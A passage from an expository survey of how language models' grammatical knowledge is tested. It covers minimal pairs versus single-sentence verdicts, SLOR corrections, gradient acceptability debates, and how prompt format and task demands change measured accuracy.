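1. Every message has exactly one correct wording, and every grammatical string has exactly one message. In ordinary language, neither is true. *Sam gave presents to the children* and *Sam gave the children presents* describe the same event, so Hu and colleagues treat them as two different messages. This saves the mathematics, but it means that P(m) includes people's preferences between wordings. Two strings can mean the same thing in the everyday sense and still not be matched.
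2. People word most messages correctly. This fails for sentences that are very hard to put together, such as Katzir's "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". Suppose people get a sentence like this wrong 60% of the time, and nine in ten of them make the same mistake. The correct version then accounts for 40% of attempts and the popular mistake for 54%, so a model that predicts text well should prefer the mistake.
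3. The error rate doesn't vary much from message to message. It may well do so if unusual messages are also harder to word. P(m) would still cancel within each pair, but the ratio K/ε would differ between pairs, and a small margin might only mean that people often get that kind of sentence wrong.
4. The grammatical string gets little of its probability from people who meant something else. *The moons emerge* is two errors away from *The moon emerges*. If the message about one moon were more than a million times as probable as the message about several, most instances of *The moons emerge* would be double slips.
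5. The ungrammatical string gets little of its probability from messages more than one error away. *A moons emerge* is one error from *The moons emerge* and two from *A moon emerges*. If the message of *A moon emerges* were over 1,000 times as probable as the other, the two-error route would contribute more.
6. Rival messages matter about equally in every pair, so P(M¹)/P(m) is roughly constant. The moon example breaks this badly. When r is 2,000, P(M¹)/P(m) is almost exactly 1 if *The moon emerge* is paired with *The moon emerges*, and 2,001 if it is paired with *The moons emerge*.

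The sixth assumption is probably the most troublesome for a test built from templates, because a program that swaps nouns doesn't account for which of them are usually singular. The error model also treats all K possible errors as equally likely, although leaving off an *-s* must be much more common than, say, putting the verb before the subject.

This reasoning is about text that people write, so it applies to a language model only if the model's probabilities are close to those of the text. Hu and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for moderately large models trained on huge amounts of internet text, and they test only base models. The assumption is less safe for chat models, because their further training rewards other things besides predicting what people write. This may be one reason Gemma 3 did worse on MultiBLiMP after chat training.

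### Testing the predictions

Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They made two main predictions besides the poor separation of unpaired sentences.

Prediction 1 is that the probabilities of the two strings in a pair rise and fall together. Taking logarithms and leaving out the small effect of 1 − ε,

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + a constant

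Both strings in a pair should be fairly probable if their message is ordinary and very improbable if it is bizarre. If string probability depended only on grammaticality, all ungrammatical strings would have about the same tiny probability, and the two strings' probabilities would not be correlated across pairs. Hu and colleagues also predicted a weaker correlation when the two strings are less close in meaning.

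They checked this on about 277,000 of the pairs, from five collections, including BLiMP and one that included 67,000 pairs of deliberately implausible sentences. For English they used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and for Chinese they used smaller models trained on Chinese text. They used a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector, then sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by the distance between the two vectors, as a measure of how close the sentences were in meaning.

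The log-probabilities were strongly correlated in both languages, and the correlation generally weakened as the distance grew. This is good evidence against the idea that ungrammatical strings all have nearly the same probability, but little evidence for the rest of the account. The strings in a pair share most of their words, so a rare word or an extra clause lowers both probabilities. A model based only on word frequency would show a similar correlation. So would a model that always gave a higher probability to the ungrammatical string, because the correlation doesn't depend on which string is more probable.

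Prediction 2, a harder test, links the margin to how much worse people think the ungrammatical string is. Hu and colleagues assume that acceptability depends on the plausibility of the message and the errors in its wording. Within a matched pair, plausibility cancels from the difference in acceptability, just as P(m) cancels from the ratio of probabilities. Only the effect of the error is left in each case, so the margin should correlate with the difference in acceptability.

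If ε and K were the same for every error, all true minimal pairs would have the same margin, and there would be no variation to correlate. Prediction 2 therefore requires some errors to be rarer than others, so that a rarer error both sounds worse and lowers the probability more. Hu and colleagues allow for this by treating ε as a typical value rather than a fixed one.

Hu and colleagues used existing ratings, in which native speakers had scored each sentence on its own from 1 to 7. The 1,883 English pairs came from papers in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. The researchers adjusted the ratings for differences in how participants used the scale and discarded pairs whose strings differed too much. One original pair matched "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" with a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck.

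In both languages, pairs with larger margins had larger differences in human ratings. The size of the margin therefore carries some information that accuracy leaves out, at least on average. In English, the correlation was weaker for less closely matched pairs, as predicted.

The Chinese data showed no clear sign of this second effect. Hu and colleagues suggest three reasons. The English pairs covered a wider range of distances in the upper part of the scale, where the drop was clearest. Chinese speakers may judge sentences on slightly different grounds. And the model that measured closeness in meaning may have been worse at Chinese.

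The small sample could be enough to explain the Chinese result. The 213 pairs are split into ten groups, so each correlation comes from at most about 21 pairs. A true correlation of 0.4 could easily come out anywhere between 0 and 0.7, which would hide a gradual decline. The result is therefore not strong evidence against the account, but evidence from only one language supports the prediction about less closely matched pairs.

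### From text to rules

If the assumptions hold, the message contributes equally to the probability of both strings, so a model that has learned how people write should prefer the grammatical one. A model that repeatedly fails on well-matched pairs has failed to learn something about the language. This also answers part of Katzir's objection. A single probability does combine likelihood and grammaticality, but comparing two strings with the same message can separate them.

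Some critics think it is unfair to compare a model's preferences within pairs to people's judgements of single sentences. Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit the system being tested. Language models learn to assign probabilities to strings, so comparing those probabilities requires only what they were trained to do.

But the derivation gives no reason to think that a model with the right preference represents a rule of grammar. The text a model learns from follows the rules, apart from occasional slips, because its writers know the language. Any method that reproduces the statistics of that text closely enough will give the same preferences. A model could pass the Rachelle test by representing whether a noun is singular and checking it against *that*, or by storing the fact that *that chair* is common and *that chairs* is rare.

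Pereira's model is a real example. It strongly prefers Chomsky's grammatical string, but it predicts each word from only the one before. It can't connect a subject with a verb several words later, so it can't have learned a general rule of agreement. In a footnote, Chomsky describes strings that would reveal this limitation. They have the form *the man who … are here*, where a phrase of any length can fill the gap. The opening words could begin a grammatical sentence and the closing words could end one, but the whole string is ungrammatical. If a model uses a fixed number of preceding words, a long enough phrase will put *man* outside that range when the model reaches *are*.

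Modern language models use far more context than the previous word, so this argument doesn't show that they lack such rules. Researchers need evidence beyond string probabilities to tell whether models represent grammaticality separately from likelihood. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on models' internal activations predict grammaticality better than string probability does, and that the classifiers' predictions correlate only moderately with string probability.

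## Gradient acceptability: from a preference between two sentences to a verdict on one

Training a classifier to predict grammaticality requires labelled sentences. Linguists get those labels mostly by asking how sentences sound to themselves or to other speakers. They observe acceptability, which is how good a sentence seems to speakers, and have to infer from it whether the sentence is grammatical, meaning that it conforms to the rules of the language.

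Acceptability and grammaticality can differ in both directions. *The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died* follows the rules of English, but people reject it because hardly anyone can keep track of it. *More people have been to Russia than I have* breaks the rules but sounds fine until one asks what it compares. Faculty of Language's *judgments and grammars* (2015), a linguistics blog post, still defends the usual practice of treating acceptability as evidence of grammaticality, arguing that the two agree over a wide enough range of sentences.

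A minimal-pair test shows only which of two strings a model prefers. Speakers can also judge whether a single sentence is acceptable, and critics of minimal pairs think a model that knows the grammar should be able to do the same. Their argument builds on an older one about what degrees of acceptability mean.

### Graded ratings and graded grammar

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, wanted sentences that were bad to varying degrees. They took 500 sentences from a corpus of British English, ran them through Google Translate into four other languages and back, and asked people online how natural the results were. One sentence about hunting came out like this:

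| Translated through | Part of the result | Mean rating (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (original) | their firepower was deadly | 3.69 |
| Spanish | their firepower was mortal | 3.00 |
| Norwegian | their firepower fatal | 2.40 |
| Chinese | When the Indians to hunt | 1.79 |
| Japanese | firepower they were fatal | 1.18 |

Individuals also gave middling ratings when they had a sliding scale, so the gradience in average ratings doesn't come only from disagreement among people who each give a firm yes or no.

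Even a middling rating from one person doesn't show that the property itself comes in degrees. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, found graded responses even for categories like "odd number" and "even number". Adults will say that 400 is a better even number than 798, although they know that both are even. Graded ratings of sentences could likewise arise if grammaticality were all-or-nothing, though this finding doesn't show that it is.

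Lau and colleagues tested whether the slider itself could explain the middling ratings for sentences. People used the same kind of slider to rate 21 numbers, from "definitely odd" to "definitely even", and 50 drawings of bodies, from very thin to very fat. They rarely used the middle of the slider for numbers but often did for bodies, and the sentence ratings looked like the body ratings. So the slider alone doesn't explain the middling ratings for sentences.

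Graded ratings might also reflect something other than grammar, since memory load or an odd meaning can make a grammatical sentence seem worse. Lau and colleagues tried to remove odd meanings by having trained linguists filter textbook examples, and the ratings of the remaining 133 sentences were still graded. However, the linguists agreed poorly on which sentences were odd, and the filter did not target sentences that are hard to process. Lau and colleagues accept that graded acceptability is compatible with a categorical grammar.

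Their argument for probabilistic knowledge is therefore that a theory of what speakers know should predict their judgements. Language models can do this fairly well when their scores are corrected for sentence length and word frequency, and nobody has built a categorical grammar with a theory of processing that does as well. On the translated sentences, the correlation between a small recurrent network's corrected scores and human ratings ranged from 0.57 in English to 0.69 in German. This is a reason to prefer the probabilistic account for now, which is all that Lau and colleagues claim.

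Some evidence for the categorical side can also be reinterpreted. Linguists can point to many sentences that everyone accepts or everyone rejects, but Lau and colleagues reply that judgements of height would also look categorical if we asked only about very tall and very short people. Sprouse, a linguist on the categorical side, found in 2007 that repeating a construction didn't make certain ungrammatical sentences seem better. He took this to mean that only grammatical sentences have a structure for repetition to strengthen. *Acceptability judgments and linguistic competence*, a review of the debate, points out that someone who believes in degrees of grammaticality can say that repetition works only on sentences near the top of the scale.

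Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, treat gradience as a nuisance that comes from processing, meaning and the task. They tested two of Lau and colleagues' models on example sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from a syntax textbook by David Adger. One was the recurrent network and the other a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. They measured success in three ways:

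- As predictors of graded ratings, the models explained 13% to 15% of the variation for the journal sentences and 27% to 31% for the textbook.
- When the researchers turned the models' scores into two categories, using whichever cut-off worked best, they explained 14% to 18% and 26% to 29%. The linguists' own labels explained 61% and 75%.
- In matched comparisons, the models preferred the wrong sentence type in 23% to 24% of the journal's contrasts and 12% to 15% of the textbook's.

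Sprouse and colleagues conclude that the models cover somewhat more of the gradience in acceptability than existing grammars do, but much less of the syntax. If they are right, predicting graded ratings isn't enough for a model to replace those grammars.

Lappin and Lau, in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, object that the "binary grammar" in the second comparison is just the marks linguists had put next to their examples, not a grammar. Those marks are themselves judgements, so the comparison shows that one group's judgements predict another's better than a small language model does. Sprouse and colleagues admit some circularity and call the figures an upper bound on what a finished categorical grammar could achieve.

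The objection works against the second measure but not the third. For the matched comparisons, Sprouse and colleagues used only contrasts in which people clearly rated the grammatical sentence higher, so the models' errors also go against human preferences. But these models were weak. BERT, an early Google model, later got 87% of the pairs right on a test built from the same two sources, without extra training on grammar. The losses that Sprouse and colleagues measured are better evidence about trigrams and small networks than about whether grammatical knowledge could be probabilistic.

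We can use the minimal-pair method without settling whether grammar is categorical or graded. If it is categorical, comparing matched sentences cancels much of the gradience that comes from sources other than grammar, and if it is graded, the comparison still shows which sentence is better.

### What people can do with one sentence and with two

Researchers who run experiments on people face the same choice. They can show two sentences and ask which is better, or show one and ask for a rating.

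Forced choice is more sensitive than asking people to rate each sentence. *The Acceptability Delta Criterion* (Vázquez Martínez, 2021) cites estimates that, if everyone judges each contrast once, ten people making forced choices are enough to detect 70% of the contrasts published in *Linguistic Inquiry* over ten years, and fifteen are enough for 80%. When participants instead give each sentence a number of their own choosing, it takes 30 to 35 people to reach 80%. Faculty of Language's *degrees of grammaticality* (2015) similarly describes speakers' rankings of pairs as very consistent, and their judgments as less clear when they have to assign values.

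But choosing one sentence over another doesn't show whether either is acceptable. In the hunting example, people would presumably choose the version that went through Chinese over the one that went through Japanese, and the original over the one that went through Spanish. We couldn't tell from these choices that the first two sentences are both bad and the other two are both fairly good. Showing sentences side by side may also change how people read them. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, note that a matched pair can draw attention to a detail people wouldn't have noticed in a single sentence.

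Many choices together can give a scale. Langsford and colleagues had people choose between randomly paired sentences, then used a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In its simplest form, each sentence has a position on a scale, and

share of people who choose A over B = Φ((a − b)/σ)

Here a and b are the positions of the two sentences, σ is the amount of random variation in the comparison, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its mean. If 84% of people choose A, A is one σ above B. The resulting scale agreed well with ordinary ratings, and both methods were more reliable than the alternatives.

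The formula contains only the difference a − b, so adding 10 to every sentence's position would change none of the predictions. Even with a complete set of choices, we could therefore rank every sentence but couldn't determine the scale's zero point or where on the scale sentences become acceptable.

Sprouse and colleagues had people compare all 7,140 pairs of the 120 possible orderings of the words in Chomsky's *colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, then used the Elo system from chess to turn the results into a ranking. Three orderings ranked above the original, including *green colorless ideas sleep furiously*. But the researchers had to leave this ranking out of their test of grammatical categories because they had no independent theory of which orderings were grammatical.

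### The same eighty sentences, with and without partners

The two methods gave sharply different results for language models in an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) collected verdicts on single sentences by asking people and models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models were two versions of GPT-3 (davinci-002 and davinci-003) and the original ChatGPT.

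The people did better than the models, especially at recognising ungrammatical sentences. The models were close to chance on some constructions, tended to say yes whatever the sentence, and often changed their answers when the researchers repeated the question. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a human grasp of what is and isn't part of the language.

A tendency to say yes can make a test-taker look more ignorant than it is. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no decisions, separates sensitivity (how well someone's impressions distinguish the two kinds of item) from bias (how readily they say yes). Suppose a model says yes to 99% of grammatical sentences and 84% of ungrammatical ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right 57.5% of the time. If its impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves in standard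 deviations is

d′ = z(0.99) − z(0.84) ≈ 2.33 − 0.99 ≈ 1.33

where z is the inverse of Φ. With the cut-off halfway between the curves, the same model would be right about 75% of the time. A comparison of two sentences needs no cut-off, so this kind of bias can't lower the score.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, wrote a partner for each of Dentella and colleagues' sentences to form minimal pairs, then compared string probabilities. They could do this for the two davinci models but not for ChatGPT. Both davinci models scored at or near 100% on every construction except center embedding, the construction in the sentence about the mouse. People had also done badly on center embedding, with 47.1% of their verdicts correct.

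The more improbable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had counted singular *themselves* as an error, but one group of participants accepted all of those sentences. The key also marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong, but 43% of participants accepted them. These people may speak a slightly different variety of English, in which case neither they nor a model that agrees with them has made a mistake.

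Finally, Hu and colleagues asked models the yes/no question again, this time with the instructions the human participants had seen and only two permitted answers. The yes-bias disappeared in every model except davinci-002. Davinci-003's verdicts were still near chance, although its preferences on the same material were almost perfect, so bias can't fully explain its poor verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, however, gave more accurate verdicts than the human participants, even when scored by the disputed key.

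All of these models are long out of date, and the 2023 result shouldn't be taken as a finding about language models in general. In 2024, it already held for only some models. The contrast within davinci-003 is still useful because it shows how little we can learn about one measure from the other. Part of that contrast comes from asking the model in words, which adds its own difficulties.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied in the same journal and developed their case in a longer article. They objected that the people had judged each sentence alone, while the models were given a second sentence for comparison. If a model needs the second sentence, they argued, it already differs from people, who don't. They also argued that if string probability reflects grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

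### Why good preferences can give poor verdicts

Lau and colleagues had already shown that no fixed threshold on string probability can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even for a perfect model. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so at most a trillion strings can have a probability of one in a trillion or more. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because there is no longest one, so any threshold above zero excludes almost all of them.

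A threshold on some corrected score is still possible. The correction Lau and colleagues favoured is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (log P(string) − sum of the log frequencies of its words) / (number of words)

Lau and colleagues give the example of *I saw a cat* and *I saw a yak*, which are about equally acceptable although *yak* is much rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that the sentences have log-probabilities of −20 and −26, and that the summed log frequencies of their words are −28 and −34. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 8 for each sentence, and dividing by its four words gives both a SLOR of 2. The division stops long sentences from scoring badly just for being long.

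In their 2025 paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues tested whether raw or corrected scores could separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. They pooled sentences from several collections, removed the pairing, and scored each sentence with GPT-2 and Llama 3. They measured separation with an ROC curve, which plots the share of grammatical sentences scoring above a cut-off against the share of ungrammatical ones, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An area of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

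The models were right on about 80% of the minimal pairs, but on the pooled sentences, none of the five scores the researchers used gave an area under the curve above 0.75. SLOR and the average log-probability per token did best.

A small calculation shows how preferences can be so much better than verdicts. Suppose each sentence's log-probability is the sum of three parts:

- a part that depends on what the sentence says and which words it uses, with a standard deviation of 5 across sentences
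- 2 extra points if the sentence is grammatical
- random noise with a standard deviation of 1

In a matched pair, both sentences have the same first part, so it cancels. Only the noise can reverse the order, and the grammatical sentence wins with a probability of

Φ(2 / √(1² + 1²)) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 92%

If the two sentences are unrelated, the first part no longer cancels:

Φ(2 / √(5² + 5² + 1² + 1²)) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 61%

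Grammar adds the same 2 points in both cases. For a verdict on one sentence, the best cut-off is halfway between the two groups' averages, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1/√26), or about 58%. The table shows what would happen if a correction removed some or all of the variation between sentences and changed nothing else.

| Standard deviation between sentences | Matched pairs | Random pairs (area under the curve) | Best verdict on one sentence |
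| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 92% | 61% | 58% |
| 2 | 92% | 74% | 67% |
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 84% |

Verdicts are less accurate than preferences even in the last row, where there is no variation between sentences. Comparing two sentences is easier than judging one, for people as well as models, so the same accuracy is weaker evidence of a capability when it comes from pairs.

The area under the curve is the percentage of random pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. Hu and colleagues' best score therefore fell from about 80% on matched pairs to at most 75% on random ones, a smaller drop than the phrase "poor separation" suggests. Accuracy in judging single sentences looks lower still. If the scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences follow bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.75 corresponds to about 68%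 correct with the best cut-off.

Better corrections could raise this figure somewhat. SLOR subtracts the full word frequencies and divides by the full length for every model. In *What Goes into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) instead used human ratings to estimate how much correction each model needs. They found that SLOR corrects too much and that larger models need less correction for word frequency because they are better at predicting rare words from context. But adjusting for length and frequency cannot remove the effect of an unusual message written in common words.

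A model with overlapping scores like these can still write almost entirely grammatical text, because grammatical errors can be rare overall even though an everyday sentence with a particular error is far more probable than Chomsky's grammatical sentence.

### Matching the size of human differences

Vázquez Martínez thinks the usual minimal-pair scoring is too lenient for a different reason. He tested models on 2,365 pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and Adger's textbook, and even a trigram model with SLOR got 75% right. He argues that either a model limited to three words at a time has learned three quarters of syntax, or the test is too easy. Correcting for guessing makes this dilemma less stark by lowering 75% to 50%, though that is still a high score for a trigram model.

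His alternative, the Acceptability Delta Criterion, uses the size of each difference as well as its direction. He first converts human ratings and model scores to standard deviations from their own averages across all the sentences. For each pair, he then takes the human difference Δh and the model's difference Δm. The model passes if

Δh and Δm have the same sign, and |Δh − Δm| < δ

With δ = 0.5, the model's difference has to be within half a standard deviation of the human one.

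| Model | Right order | Also within 1 SD | Also within 0.5 SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT with further training on linguists' labels | 94% | 56% | 31% |
| BERT without further training | 87% | 66% | 38% |
| Trigram model with SLOR | 75% | 52% | 30% |

The paper's summary pairs 94% with 38%, but the figures come from different versions of BERT. The version that starts at 94% falls to 31%, one percentage point above the trigram model.

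The criterion almost erases the difference between a model that orders 94% of the pairs correctly and one that orders 75% correctly, which makes it hard to accept as a better measure of grammatical knowledge. The scoring may be part of the reason. Vázquez Martínez scored the further-trained BERT by multiplying its verdict, +1 or −1, by its confidence, which is always at least 0.5. No sentence could therefore score between −0.5 and 0.5, the range that would mark it as borderline.

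Converting scores to standard deviations causes another problem for models scored by probability. The standard deviation is calculated over all sentences, so it includes the variation that pairing was meant to cancel. In the calculation above, it is about 5.2, so a grammatical advantage of 2 points becomes a difference of only 0.4. If people's ratings for the same pair differ by 1.5 standard deviations, the model fails, however reliably it prefers the right sentence.

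Correlations avoid this problem because they don't depend on the units. For the versions of BERT without further training, the size of the differences correlated with the size of people's differences at 0.38 to 0.39, so the models' differences loosely track how bad an error seems to people.

Whether a model's score differences should match the size of human differences depends on what causes gradience in human judgments, which is debated. If the size of a human difference comes partly from memory load and other limits on processing, a model could know every rule and still get the sizes wrong. The Acceptability Delta Criterion is a reasonable test of whether a model predicts human acceptability, but it tests grammatical knowledge only if differences in acceptability come mainly from the grammar.

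### Does a missing threshold count against knowledge?

The lack of a raw string probability threshold separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences is not evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge, because a perfect model of English wouldn't have one either. Failure to separate them with SLOR is weak evidence, because the calculation above shows that a model can be highly sensitive to grammar and still separate pooled sentences badly.

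Leivada and colleagues are right that people do better. Human ratings have no obvious threshold either, since Sprouse and colleagues found no break between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences when they ordered them by average rating. But the two groups overlapped much less than they do in the models' scores. For the journal sentences, the correlation between ratings and linguists' labels was 0.78. If the ratings in each group follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an area under the curve of about 0.96, and to about 89% correct with the best cut-off. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the ratings are averages over many participants and the labels came from human judgements, but 0.96 is still far above the models' 0.75.

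When people rate sentences, they evidently discount much of what makes a sentence improbable, whereas string probability includes it. A model may therefore be able to tell which sentences are grammatical even if this is largely not apparent from its string probabilities. Classifiers trained on internal activations predicted grammaticality better than string probability did. GPT-4's verdicts were also better than those of the human participants, although string probabilities from large models separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones poorly.

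The missing threshold matters only for some claims. Matched pairs can support the claim that a model has learned agreement, because that claim is about the effect of one rule with everything else held constant. To show that a model can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, we need a test on single sentences. A teacher checking an essay, for example, has one version of each sentence and no correct partner to compare it with. If the teacher used a cut-off on string probability, the model that got 92% of pairs right in the calculation would judge about 58% of sentences correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

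In principle, a program could find a comparison sentence by making small changes to the original and checking whether the model assigns any of the results a much higher probability. This would answer part of Leivada and colleagues' objection, and it should work for *Rachelle had bought that chairs*. But small changes also turn the acceptable sentence *The moons emerge* into the far more probable *The moon emerges*. The program would need a way to distinguish changes that alter the message from changes that correct a mistake.

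## How the test format changes the result

Judging one sentence is harder than comparing two, and other changes in a test's format can matter just as much. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the word. An experimenter who tested only whether they could say the word would wrongly conclude that they didn't know it.

Speaking would be a task demand in that experiment, a difficulty unrelated to the capability under test. Hu and Frank distinguish task demands from the difficulty of the subject itself. In an arithmetic test, bigger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while word problems add a task demand because the child must also understand a story. Removing the stories makes the score depend less on reading without making the arithmetic easier.

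Producing an answer can be harder for a language model than choosing one, even though the model doesn't have to control speech muscles and is trained to predict text. As with the questions about the coat and the bus, the right answer can be more probable than the listed alternatives without being probable enough for the model to write it. If the right answer is the model's most probable answer, it will also beat the alternatives on any list, as long as the prompt stays the same. Putting the options in the prompt changes the probabilities, and the model may then choose a wrong option that it would never have written unaided.

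### Prompts and probabilities in older models

Researchers can also read a model's probabilities directly or ask it a question about language. If a model handled such questions perfectly, the probabilities it gave *is* and *are* when asked which word comes next after *The keys to the cabinet* would match the ones it gave when continuing the text.

Hu and Levy compared the two approaches on six models, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 era. The four tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible last word (*The archer released the arrow* or *interview*), judging single sentences, and choosing the better of two sentences. Direct probabilities nearly always did at least as well as any of the three prompts. The prompted answers matched the probabilities less closely the further the task was from predicting the next word.

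Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks linguistic knowledge. Their results support this well, since models often gave the right sentence a higher probability but answered the question wrongly. The results are weaker evidence that probabilities are the better measure in general. Hu and Levy tested only six models, and they had to approximate Flan-T5's sentence probabilities by hiding one word at a time, because it was trained to fill gaps in text.

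### A gap that shrinks as models grow

Task demands hurt the performance of younger children more than that of older ones, and Hu and Frank asked whether the same is true of weaker models compared with stronger ones. They tested 13 open models without chat training, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). In each of four domains, they compared a less demanding test format with a more demanding one.

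| Domain | Example | Less demanding | More demanding | Does the gap shrink with size? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analogical reasoning | Continuing a pattern in a grid of digits | Forced choice | Production | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | The price of the coat | Forced choice | Production | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | The last word of a passage | Probability | Prompt | Yes (p = 0.005) |
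| Grammar | *That chair* or *that chairs* | String probability | Prompted judgement | Yes (p = 0.046) |

For word prediction, the gap is the difference in the log-probability of the right word. In the other domains, Hu and Frank measured it in log odds, where p₁ is accuracy in the less demanding format and p₂ accuracy in the more demanding one:

gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

The main exception was Pythia, a family of models with much less training data than the others, whose gaps hardly changed with size.

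Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. Its performance levelled off early when measured by direct word predictions, but kept improving when measured by prompting. Someone who used only prompting would have concluded that the capability appeared later than it did. Claims that a capability "emerges" at a certain model size have the same weakness, because that size depends on the test.

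In the reasoning domains, though, guessing alone could produce a shrinking gap. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and chooses at random among n options for the rest. In production, where a lucky guess is unlikely, it scores about k. The formula for guessing then gives

gap = log(1 + 1 / ((n − 1) × k))

With two options, the gap is 2.4 for a model that knows 10% of the answers and 0.8 for one that knows 80%. The gap shrinks as the model improves, even though no task demand is hiding what the model knows. The two language domains don't have this problem, because both grammar formats have a chance level of 50% and the word prediction test has no options to guess from. These domains are the better evidence for Hu and Frank's explanation, although the grammar result is barely significant and each domain used a single prompt.

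A forced choice can make a weak model look more capable than it is, as happened in a test of reflective reasoning. The larger models strongly preferred intuitive but wrong answers, such as $3 in a question about a coat. The small models scored higher because they slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but they were unlikely to write either, since they gave much higher probabilities to odd answers that weren't on the list.

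### Larger and newer models

Hu and Frank's models are small and old by 2026 standards. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. They used string probabilities and eight prompts to test each model on 1,048 minimal pairs from BLiMP and *Linguistic Inquiry*. String probabilities were more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while prompts were more accurate for models at or above that size.

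The two methods often disagreed about which pairs were hard. Song and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 between them, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If both methods get 90% of pairs right, a kappa of 0.25 means that they agree on 86.5% of pairs, but that each method gets about two thirds of the other's errors right. A list of the rules a model hasn't learned would therefore depend heavily on which method was used to make it.

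Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's prompted answers report its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict the model's own margins better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage, even among the largest models. On the 294 pairs that divided the models, the correlation between a model's answers and its own margins never exceeded 0.25. A different set-up might still find self-knowledge, but this result suggests that a correct answer to a grammar question draws on knowledge of the language without showing which sentence the model would be more likely to write.

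Prompts also differ among themselves. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared nine ways of scoring minimal pairs. One puts each sentence after a line stating that the following sentence is grammatically acceptable, then compares the probabilities of the resulting texts. Another asks about each sentence separately and computes

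score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

The sentence with the higher score wins, so a model that leans towards "yes" loses nothing. These are some of the accuracies on BLiMP:

| Method | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, chat | Qwen2 57B, base | Qwen2 57B, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String probability | 79.6% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| String probability in a template | 84.4% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
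| "Which is acceptable, A or B?" | 77.4% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| "Is this acceptable?", compared within pairs | 73.6% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

Chat training lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 2.5 points when measured by string probability, but raised it by 15.3 points when the model was asked a yes/no question. So Gemma 3's lower MultiBLiMP score after chat training doesn't necessarily mean that it lost any grammatical knowledge.

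No method was best throughout. On a Chinese test, the template scored highest for every model, and Llama 3's chat version scored 80.4% with plain string probability but only 69.2% when asked to choose A or B. Ide and colleagues attribute part of the A-or-B question's weakness to models favouring one letter. They showed each pair in a single random order, whereas Song and colleagues averaged over both orders, which cancels a simple preference for one position. Combining votes from the template and the yes/no question did better than either alone, reaching 90.2% with Qwen2 on BLiMP, as expected if the two methods fail on different pairs.

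Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) report in *Explain-then-Process* that models often explain a grammar rule correctly but fail to apply it when judging sentences. They had a large model write a short explanation of the relevant rule and added it to the prompt. With both this explanation and step-by-step reasoning, the average gap between small and large models fell from 13.0 points to 5.8. But the explanation may have taught the small models the rule, so the improvement doesn't show that they already knew it.

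Asking directly works well with recent chat models. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, asked five models to choose between sentences in 1,184 pairs based on examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*. Human participants chose the sentence that linguists prefer about 93% of the time, and most of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, did better. Changing the prompt made little difference. The models did worst on binding (the rules for words like *himself*), with pairs such as *Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself* and the same sentence with *herself*. The original examples had been in print for over a decade, so some may have been in the training data.

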